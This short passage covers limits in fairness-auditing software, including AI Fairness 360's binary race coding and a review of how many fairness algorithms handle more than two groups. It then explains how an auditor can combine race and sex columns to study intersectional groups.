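Software can restrict the choice of groups. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit codes race as "white" and "non-white" for algorithms that accept only two groups. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only 7 of those papers reported results for more than one attribute.

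If a tool accepts one attribute with many values, an auditor can join the columns for race and sex into a single column with values such as "black woman" and "white man". The tool then treats each combination as a group. To get results by race and by sex, the auditor still has to run the tool on each original column.
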